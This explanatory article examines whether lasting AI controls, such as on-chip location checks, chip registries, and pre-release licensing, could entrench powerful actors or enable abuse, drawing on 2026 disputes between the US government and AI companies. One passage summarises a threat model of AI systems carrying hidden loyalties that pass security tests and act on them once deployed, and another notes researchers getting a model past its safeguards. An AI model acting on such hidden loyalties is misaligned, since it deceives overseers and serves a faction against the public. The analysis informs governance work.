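# Risks that lasting AI controls entrench established powers or enable abuse

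## What lasting AI controls are and why some want them built now

Durable governance infrastructure is technical, legal or administrative machinery for controlling artificial intelligence (AI) that outlasts the officials who set it up and the rules it first served. Examples would include a chip that slows down when its government permit expires, a national register of AI chips, and an agency with the staff and legal power to inspect large AI projects. Parts of this machinery already exist. Researchers and lawmakers who worry about dangerous uses of AI want more of it, and some want it soon. Others think it could do harm that would be hard to undo.

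### Compute and the supply chain for chips

Most of the proposals target compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Training is the stage in which a model learns from data, and engineers measure the compute it uses in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that chips perform. Outside researchers estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Work on this scale takes thousands of specialised chips in one place. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. By January 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

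Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI, explain why a government might regulate AI through its hardware. A large cluster is hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and capacity that one customer is using is unavailable to anyone else. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Data and algorithms are harder to control because anyone who has downloaded a file can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s and failed. A finished model is also a file, and one copy may need only a few dozen chips to run. Hardware controls therefore work much better on the training of the largest models than on the later use of copies.

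Very few companies make the chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the usual AI chips, when Sastry and colleagues wrote, though Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips in volume. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC carries out about 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication. TSMC's factories depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* records that the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of these machines. Stages like these are chokepoints, meaning that the few actors who control them can deny access to everyone else. Ownership of the finished chips is also becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in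 early 2024.

### The proposed controls

On-chip mechanisms are functions in a chip's hardware or firmware that report on or limit how, where or by whom the chip is used. A chip registry is a ledger in which makers, sellers and resellers record every transfer of AI chips, so that auditors can notice when chips go missing. Under training-run reporting, developers tell the government about any model whose training exceeds a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Customer checks would require cloud companies to identify anyone renting large amounts of compute, as banks have long had to identify their customers. Licences go further by requiring chip sellers or model developers to get permission beforehand.

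Some of these controls are already law. The United States requires licences to export advanced chips to certain countries, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty mechanisms for readiness and finds that export controls and cloud companies' billing records are usable today, while registries and customer checks need some engineering or coordination. On-chip counters that measure computation and hardware off-switches still need research and lack working prototypes. These are one engineer's ratings, based on published work, but they mean that much of the argument concerns devices nobody has built yet.

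Location checks on chips have come closest to becoming a legal requirement. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify that nobody has diverted exported AI chips to places such as China. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and periodic on-site audits could satisfy it in place of a technical device. In November 2026 the bill was one of three chip security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has described the bill's tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately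 that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, judges location checks feasible at a real but bearable cost, but adds that they have serious shortcomings which have had too little attention.

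### Three kinds of durability

Controls built into a chip physically last as long as the chip works. They "travel with" it, in the words of Sastry and colleagues, and keep operating wherever the chip goes and whoever owns it. Estimates of a chip's working life vary widely. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives one to three years, because of heat, electrical stress and the speed of newer chips. Large cloud companies write off their AI hardware over five or six years, though a critic in Fortune (2026) thinks it loses its value in about three. Experts interviewed for CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) expected a chip to train large models for 18 months to three years and then do lighter work for several more. The cloud company CoreWeave plans to keep renting out Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip through 2029, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100 Could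 Remain in Active AI Use Through 2029*.

Part of this disagreement is about how to measure a chip's lifespan. A chip stops being competitive for the largest training runs well before it stops being worth running, and the longer period is the one that matters for a control that somebody might abuse. A function in a chip that goes on sale in 2028 could still be active in 2037 if the chip stays in use as long as CoreWeave plans to use the A100. That is one company's plan for one product, so nine years is better treated as a plausible upper figure than as the norm. Chips without the function also stay in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a transition in which older chips would run for years with limited guarantees or none, and supporters give this as a reason not to wait.

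The durability of a legal control depends on what repeal requires. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump needed only a signature to revoke it in January 2025. Undoing an act of Congress takes another act, and undoing a formal regulation takes a new rulemaking. Legislators can make a law easier to update by letting officials adjust particular numbers. The EU did this for the threshold in its AI Act, but Ansari observes that the Act has no formula for automatic adjustment.

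Administrative durability is harder to see in a statute book. An agency acquires staff whose jobs depend on a programme, companies don't want to waste the money they have spent on compliance, and some firms earn more with the rule than without it. CSET's researchers sensibly recommend that a certified third party run the servers for checking chip locations, to avoid conflicts of interest, but that operator would also have a contract to defend. No AI control is old enough to show how strong this effect will be. The 2023 order had little time to acquire such defenders and was quickly revoked.

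A control built into chips can outlast the law that required it. If Congress repealed a requirement for an on-chip function, new chips could leave it out, but chips already in data centres would still contain it. Someone would have to disable it with an update, and would need the means and a reason to do so.

### The case for building early

Supporters argue that because only a few countries host the supply chain for advanced chips, only a few would have to agree before every new AI chip carried a given function. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers make this argument in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from CNAS, an American security think tank. They add that chips from leading firms already have many of the necessary features, which on the iPhone, for example, block unauthorised applications. The chips mainly lack protection against a capable adversary who has physical possession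 of them, and the report estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to add it.

Ansari derives a deadline from this. Development would take up to four years, and replacing enough old chips with new ones would take about four more, for a total of roughly six to eight years or longer. Work begun in 2026 would therefore take effect between 2032 and 2034 at the earliest. Ansari estimates that chip manufacturing will stay concentrated enough for governments to impose requirements until around 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and around 2036 on optimistic ones. Starting immediately would just about meet the pessimistic date if all goes well, while starting in 2030 would at best produce results around 2036, the optimistic date.

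The closing dates are scenarios, and the evidence for them is mixed. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest generation, the 2-nanometre class, to market before TSMC. That weakens TSMC's control over advanced chips but does little to weaken the control of the United States and its allies, since Intel is American and Samsung is South Korean. Production in China would matter far more, and the assessments of it that Ansari collects range from "generations behind" to near parity with recent Western designs. Advances in software could also reduce the leverage that comes from controlling chips. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on machines spread across continents, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Sastry and colleagues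 accept this but expect the most capable models to keep needing the most compute, in which case hardware controls would still affect whoever develops them.

If the window closes between 2032 and 2036, a mechanism that becomes widespread in 2034 might be fully effective for only a couple of years, while the chips and the agencies would remain. Supporters do not dwell on this, but a short window is a reason to hurry only if the benefits in those years outweigh the lasting drawbacks.

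Another reason to start early is to gain practice. International control of nuclear materials took decades to build, and Ansari wants governments to start developing common standards for registries and customer checks now, so that working institutions exist when the harder technology arrives. The CNAS paper proposes putting early versions in the firmware of exported chips, then moving to tamper-evident hardware, and offering public prizes to anyone who finds a flaw. CSET's researchers would let companies try several methods of location checking before the government settled on one.

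These arguments don't justify mandating everything at once. Ansari warns against laws that depend on mechanisms still being researched, because unenforceable mandates damage regulators' credibility. He wants governments to fund the research first. Building early can mean prototypes and trials, which are fairly easy to abandon, or a legal duty to put a function in every chip, which is hard to undo. The need for practice supports prototypes and trials. Only the argument from leverage supports a legal duty, the option that worries critics most.

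### Durability as a danger

One attraction of on-chip functions, according to Aarne, Fist and Withers, is that once mandatory, "they need not be used immediately". A government could install them now and decide later what to require, which would let it respond quickly to a new threat. But that decision would fall to whoever held power at the time. The hardware would check whether an instruction carried the right cryptographic signature, and could not check whether the people who signed it were acting lawfully or wisely. Supporters value a control that a change of government or a lobbying campaign could not easily remove, while critics fear that an abusive or mistaken control would be equally hard to remove.

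Sastry and colleagues favour exploring regulation through compute, but they concede many of its risks, writing that it can also be used to "prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". The first unintended consequence they list is a loss of privacy. Almost every part of life now runs through computers, and monitoring computation could expose it, although most of their proposals concern companies. A regulator that collected details of how the leading models were made would also be an obvious target for spies, and a leak could give those methods to the rivals the rules were supposed to slow down. They also expect economic harm if permits and checks burden a technology that has grown largely because people could use it without asking permission. The last risk they list is the concentration of power. Intruders might hijack a remote off-switch, companies might use the state's new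 authority for their own ends, and governments with central control of an essential resource have in the past suppressed dissent and made poor economic decisions.

The same authors recommend five limits:

- Leave out consumer hardware and chips that are not for AI. By their estimate, data-centre AI chips were fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022.
- Use methods that protect privacy, ideally ones that tell a regulator only whether a computation complied with the rules.
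- Keep controls on compute for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards.
- Review thresholds, lists of controlled technology and methods of detection at least once a year.
- Write safeguards into statute where possible, such as restrictions on what regulators may ask for, protection for whistle-blowers, internal inspectors, public reports and review by courts.

These limits are sensible, but they do not restrain all three kinds of durability equally. A yearly review can change a threshold and a court can stop an agency, but neither can remove a circuit from a chip. Engineers could build privacy protections into the hardware itself, but most of the other limits depend on later governments continuing to honour them, and a government intent on abuse would be the least likely to do so. Sastry and colleagues call many of their ideas exploratory, and they disagree with one another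 about which controls, if any, would be desirable.

Critics of installing such controls now make four objections. Governments or hackers could use the controls for surveillance, coercion or sabotage. Established AI companies could shape the rules to keep smaller competitors out, a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. Lawmakers who do not yet understand the risks could cause lock-in, where mistaken rules or systems are hard to change even after people recognize the mistake. Other countries could reject the controls as tools of one state's dominance, so the controls would lack legitimacy, meaning that those they govern would not accept them as rightful.

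## How powers built for safety could be turned to other uses

The objection about abuse applies to a licensing office as much as to a function in a chip. Laid out in full, it has five premises:

1. Durable governance infrastructure makes it cheaper to control who uses AI and how, whatever the reason for controlling them.
2. The infrastructure outlasts the people who built it.
3. Sooner or later, somebody who wants to misuse it will hold it.
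4. The safeguards against misuse will fail when that happens.
5. Without the infrastructure, the same person would find the misuse harder.

If all five premises are true, building the infrastructure raises the expected harm from abuses of power. Governments might still be right to build it, because the disasters it prevents could be worse. But some premises are better supported than others. There is good evidence that such infrastructure lasts and that it makes at least some kinds of control easier. It is less certain that safeguards fail, and events in the United States since 2025 cast real doubt on the idea that a government without purpose-built AI controls would find coercion hard.

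### Gradual misuse and sudden misuse

Misuse can develop slowly through function creep, the spread of a tool or dataset from the purpose that justified it to other purposes. Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch scholar of law and technology, noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had analysed it. In *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), he defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a data-processing system. The change is transformative if the system starts doing a different kind of thing, and imperceptible if people fail to recognise it as a change that needs discussion. Koops uses this imperceptibility to distinguish function creep from ordinary innovation.

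A government might introduce a location check on exported chips to catch smuggling to China. Adding another embargoed country to the list would serve the same purpose, but using the same signals to watch which domestic companies are building up their computing power would serve a new one. If officials began doing that by changing a setting, without asking the legislature, it would be function creep in Koops's sense. If the legislature openly debated and approved the new use, the decision might still be a bad one, but it would not be function creep. Koops had data systems in mind, and many of the known cases involve government databases, but legal powers can shift to new uses in the same way.

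Misuse can also begin suddenly. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that some future technology might let a small group cause mass destruction cheaply. Civilisation could then survive only with far stronger policing and global governance than it has now, perhaps including surveillance of nearly everyone. Bostrom concedes that building such a capacity creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later ruler uses the existing system to oppress people, even if its builders never intended that.

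Bostrom offers two replies. The first is that the system could be designed to require consent from several independent parties before it operates, and to show each official only the information that the task requires. The second is that a careful project begun in a calm period might reduce the danger of totalitarianism by forestalling a worse one begun in a crisis. On this view, going without the infrastructure would not leave people safer. He presents both replies as possibilities and does not estimate how often either would work.

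The controls that governments are now considering for AI are much narrower than Bostrom's surveillance system. Most would cover data-centre chips and the companies that use them. These controls would not by themselves create a police state, but they would give whoever runs them power over a resource that may become very important to armies and governments. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who want to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to go along with them, and that their possible refusal is one of the main protections a democracy has. AI that could do the same work would remove that protection.

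They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a general could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that pass every security test and act on those loyalties once an army has deployed them. Or a few insiders could have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They recommend that AI developers set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several parties so that nobody has a monopoly. They also recommend that governments adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

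Critics of lasting controls can draw on part of the three researchers' report. An office that decides who gets the strongest models early could create the exclusive access the researchers fear, and a remote off-switch could let one faction disable everyone else's computers. But the researchers also want more government oversight of AI companies, and inspecting a company that might be hiding loyalties in its models requires legal powers. Their report is better read as an argument about which controls to build, and how many people should have to agree before anyone uses them, than as an argument against controls.

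### Where control gets cheaper, and how long it lasts

How much easier the infrastructure makes control depends on what a government wants to control. Purpose-built controls add little when a model runs on its developer's own servers, because officials can already order the developer to switch it off.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. To stop a particular use of such models, or of privately owned chips, a government today would have to find the machines and send somebody to each one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes chip-level controls with these models in mind, including limits on the computing power available to work whose nature cannot be verified, and geofencing, which ties a chip to approved places. Such controls would therefore add most to a government's power over the people who now depend least on any company or cloud provider. The paper lists protecting civil liberties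 among the problems that designers still have to address.

Legal powers also last, and two American statutes from 2018 show how they can be put to new uses. The export control act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that officials have used these letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act lets departments exclude suppliers that endanger their systems. In 2026 the Trump administration used the supply chain act, and most likely the export control act too, against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

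Congress is unlikely to have had chatbots in mind when it passed either law. National security was still the stated purpose eight years later, so a defender could call both uses ordinary applications of a broad power. But the breadth of the export order was new. It covered access by any foreign national anywhere, including inside the United States, and the Commerce Department issued it in an unpublished letter. By Koops's test, which is whether people had a chance to recognise and debate the change, the order looks a good deal like function creep. In these cases, a grant of discretion lasted without depending on any lasting hardware.

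### The odds of an abusive holder

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that somebody willing to misuse the infrastructure comes to control it. The chance of this happening at least once in 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Over nine years, a plausible upper figure for the working life of a chip, the chance is about 17%. The 20-year figure falls to about 10% if the annual chance is 0.5%, and rises to about 64% if it is 5%.

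Nobody has measured the yearly chance of misuse, and it depends heavily on what counts as misuse. Leaders of established democracies rarely try to seize permanent power. Unlawful retaliation against a company is a much less extreme form of misuse, and a federal judge found in August 2026 that the US government had engaged in it. The calculation also treats each year as independent, but the same people hold office for years at a time, and a leader intent on abuse may find ways to stay longer than others.

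The more serious gap is that 33% is the chance of having an abusive holder, and says nothing about how much harm the infrastructure would add. That person would also command the police, the tax authorities and the existing export controls. A better sum looks like this:

added harm = P × (H₁ − H₀)

Here P is the chance that the holder is abusive, H₁ is the harm an abusive holder would be expected to do with the infrastructure, allowing for the chance that safeguards hold, and H₀ is the harm the same person would do without it. With P at 0.33 and H₁ at 100 on some scale, the added harm is 0.33 × 20, or about 7, if H₀ is 80, and 0.33 × 90, or about 30, if H₀ is 10.

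H₁ could even be lower than H₀. If the law that created the infrastructure also took away cruder powers that officials had been using in its absence, building the infrastructure would make abuse less harmful. People who argue from the 33% alone leave out the comparison between H₁ and H₀, which decides the answer.

### The Pentagon, Anthropic and the courts

Safeguards may fail because officials who want to abuse a power can often keep their reasons secret, and judges tend to defer to the government on security. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested this argument in 2026, although it involved ordinary procurement powers.

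Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract barred the use of Claude for autonomous lethal warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded agreement within three days. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's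 products within 180 days.

The department had sent two letters citing different statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 22 days after Anthropic received the letters. In her opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she found that the company had received no notice and no chance to respond, and that the department had ignored procedures Congress required, including a duty to consider less intrusive measures. Lin's (2026) order left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means, but she objected to punishing the company. In her final decision on 27 August, reported in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*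 (2026), she wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

The government won the other case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that on 8 April a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington declined to pause the second designation, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". The panel weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that the department had ample support for its view that Claude posed a security risk of the kind the statute covers.

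So the claim that safeguards will fail is too strong as a general rule. One court stopped the government within about three weeks, partly because Congress had written into law the steps officials had to follow. It is also unsettled whether the other court failed. A military that must be able to rely on its software has a reasonable case for avoiding a supplier that reserves the right to restrict lawful uses, and in the majority's view no abuse took place.

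The case still gives critics two reasons to worry. The April panel gave the government more latitude because of a war, and emergencies are when a government is most likely to use AI controls aggressively. The government could also choose between two statutes, and although it lost under one, its win under the other was enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. When powers overlap like this, the one with the weakest safeguards can decide the outcome. Timing also hurt Anthropic, because the 180 days allowed for removal ran out in early September, about three weeks before the appeals court ruled.

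### Coercion without purpose-built controls

In the summer of 2026, the US government used a letter and a request to control which AI models reached the public, although it had no licensing law for models and no off-switches in chips. This suggests that abuse would not be hard without special legal or technical controls.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory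 licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models.

On 12 June, ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including access for its own foreign staff. The government's letter gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

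In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and that in one instance the model produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. This account comes from the company that was subject to the controls. The models did have unusual hacking abilities, and officials may have known something they chose not to disclose.

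Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI confirmed that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. It also said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The White House cleared a wider launch in early July after technical testing, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

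Legal limits did less than some people expected. Writing in Just Security on 8 June, J. Benton Heath predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any permit scheme that lacked plausible backing in statute. But courts can act only if somebody sues. Anthropic instead complied and negotiated. OpenAI agreed to a request, which is hard to challenge because it formally forces nobody to do anything. Both companies also depend on the government's goodwill in other matters, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

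The US government has used export licensing to seek a share of chipmakers' revenue. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip designed to stay within earlier export limits, in China. That August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 in return for licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. The arrangement's legality was doubtful from the start, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export act forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a rule to put the payment into effect. In December 2025 Trump announced a similar arrangement for the H200, a stronger chip, with a 25% share for the government.

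The payment is hard to defend on security grounds. If selling the chip to China is dangerous, a share of the revenue does not make it safer, and if the sale is harmless, there was no security reason to require a licence. A power that Congress granted for another purpose became a way to raise money, and the companies had little reason to resist because the alternative was no sales at all.

These cases count against the premise that misuse would be harder without AI-specific controls. H₀ in the sum above is already high for models that American companies host on their own servers. But the cases do not show that older controls are harmless. The government's leverage came from lasting legal powers it had built for other purposes, and it could not have sold exemptions from export licensing without a licensing system.

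The result also does not carry over to every kind of control. A letter to Anthropic works because Anthropic is an American company that obeys American law. A letter would not reach a laboratory abroad that already owned its chips, but an on-chip function might. The June order was also crude. It cut off a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, including many Americans the order did not cover, and the government withdrew the order after 18 days. The clumsiness of the available tools may be part of what now protects people from abuse, because a control that could disable one unpopular customer's chips and leave everyone else's running would probably meet less resistance and might stay in force longer.

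### A framework without a public text

The voluntary framework that the June order called for was finished by August, and the administration has kept it secret. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group wants to know what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority it rests on.

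The administration declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement it had made with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter dated 30 October, the administration withheld all 30 records, which total 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), one is the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July, and another 28 are messages to AI companies naming the partners cleared for early access to a model. The government argues that the names come from confidential customer lists and that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security.

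Anyone who wanted to steal a model with strong hacking abilities would like to know who has it, which is a good reason to withhold the names but a weaker one to withhold the rules. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…*, notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A company that suspects unfair treatment has no published standard to compare its case with.

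Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis, works at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that also published his *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In it, he imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but with all the lists secret, voters could not easily find out if it did. The example connects the framework to the worry about exclusive access in *AI-Enabled Coups*.

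Some structure is now appearing, though there is still no statute. On 3 December 2026 the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord with the leading developers. One goal is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

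### Two readings of the same events

Some commentators conclude that officials will abuse discretion once they have a tool for exercising it. When Trump signed the June order, a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, predicted that the voluntary programme would turn into compulsory pre-approval. By 26 June the writer considered the prediction correct (*What Should Be Done*, 2026). The James Madison Institute, another think tank, explains that officials can ask for concessions if government approval is all that stands between a company and its revenue. The early concessions may serve the public, while later ones may concern what a model is allowed to say.

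Anthropic's conduct after the June order fits the first half of that prediction. When it announced that the controls were ending, it also promised the government expanded early access to new models, staff to work beside government testers, and a significant amount of computing power for government research. The company describes some of this as a continuation of earlier cooperation, and most of it is sensible safety work. But the list of commitments is long, and Anthropic made them just after its two newest models had been off the market for over two weeks.

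The institute's reasoning applies to any approval required before release, even one that Congress has carefully designed, so it is a strong argument against licences in general. It is a weaker argument against controls that give nobody a veto over products, such as a duty to report large training runs, although officials could misuse those reports in other ways.

Others draw the opposite lesson, that improvised power is worse than power with limits written into law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The lawyers in Just Security say the Commerce Department may have no option but one-off private orders unless the government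 is willing to consider wider safety rules. Conner would give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to overturn the restriction. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, wants free-speech protections in any licensing of model weights (the files that make up a trained model), even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

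The Anthropic litigation gives this second view some support. Judge Lin could hold the Pentagon to procedures because Congress had written them into law. A court would find that much harder under the June order, which sets its threshold through a classified process and states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. But statutes don't always restrain officials. The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation under an act of Congress, and the order to withdraw two models probably rested on one as well. Broad security powers, though lawful, leave officials free to choose their targets. To restrain officials, a law needs criteria specific enough for a judge to apply and deadlines short enough for a company to stay in business until it wins.

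A new licensing law would also leave the old powers in place unless it repealed or limited them. An administration that disliked the new procedures could go back to sending private letters under the export act, much as the Pentagon relied on a second procurement statute. Conner's proposal addresses this by applying disclosure and court review to any restriction on a model, whatever authority the government uses. H₁ could then fall below H₀, and the new law could leave companies and their users better protected than they are today. If the safeguards covered only the new law, Congress would be adding to the government's existing powers, and the abuse argument would apply in full.

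Congress can limit the Commerce Department's letters in this way because a judge can declare a letter void, and the company can then switch its models back on. But a chip that has received a validly signed command to stop will stay stopped until someone with the right key sends another command, so legal limits on chip controls do little unless the people who hold the keys will obey the court.

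## When an on-chip control is a backdoor or a kill switch

Engineers have proposed several functions for AI chips, and most of them could not stop a chip from working. Critics tend to call all of them backdoors or kill switches, while supporters tend to reject both words. A backdoor is a means of access to a device that its owner did not agree to and cannot remove. A kill switch is a function that lets someone other than the owner disable a device remotely. Four questions help to decide whether either word fits:

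- Does the owner know the function is there?
- Did the owner consent to it?
- Can the owner remove it?
- Can an outsider use it to stop the chip?

The first three questions help determine whether a control is a backdoor. The last determines whether it is a kill switch, which it can be even if the owner knew about the function and agreed to it.

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues describe four groups of mechanisms: verifiable reports about what chips have computed, controls on how chips are linked, location verification, and offline licensing. The paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to develop the tools so that governments and AI developers can later choose whether to use them. They discuss remote disabling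 as something a regulator could add to location checks, not as a separate group.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification usually works by timing a chip's replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over an encrypted connection. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has, and the server checks the signature and measures the delay. A signal takes time to travel, so the delay shows the maximum distance the chip can be from the server.

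Light moves through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way:

200,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within 1,000 km of the server, and probably much closer, because internet routes are indirect and equipment along the way adds delay. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away. If the server is in Hanoi, the chip could still be in Guangzhou, about 800 km away. A reply in 1 millisecond would put the chip within 100 km of the server. Readings from several servers narrow the location further, because the chip must lie where the circles around them all overlap.

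The delay in a chip's reply doesn't show what the chip is computing or who is using it. A chip would reply equally fast whether it was designing a drug or a weapon. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Chips used remotely in this way could still pass a location check.

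An owner who wants to cheat gains little by slowing the replies down, because that only enlarges the area where the chip might be, and a regulator can assume that a chip it cannot locate has been smuggled. O'Gara and colleagues worry more about replies that arrive sooner than expected. If the server's operator assumes that ordinary internet traffic covers only 100,000 km per second, a 10-millisecond reply seems to put the chip within 500 km. A smuggler with a private fibre line could then keep it up to 1,000 km away. An owner might also copy the private key into a second chip, leave that chip in a permitted country to answer the server, and ship the first one elsewhere. To prevent this, the chip has to store the key where its owner cannot read it.

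A location check alone does not stop anything. But a regulator could combine it with a command that deactivates chips found in a forbidden country, or engineers could design the chip to work out its own position and restrict itself. A faulty reading could then halt a lawful data centre.

### Metering use and limiting connections

Metering produces a signed record of how much work a chip has done. The meter counts activity such as clock cycles, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory, preferably inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the chip that the owner cannot easily tamper with. In a process called attestation, the chip signs the count with its private key, and a regulator with the matching public key can confirm that the figure came from that chip.

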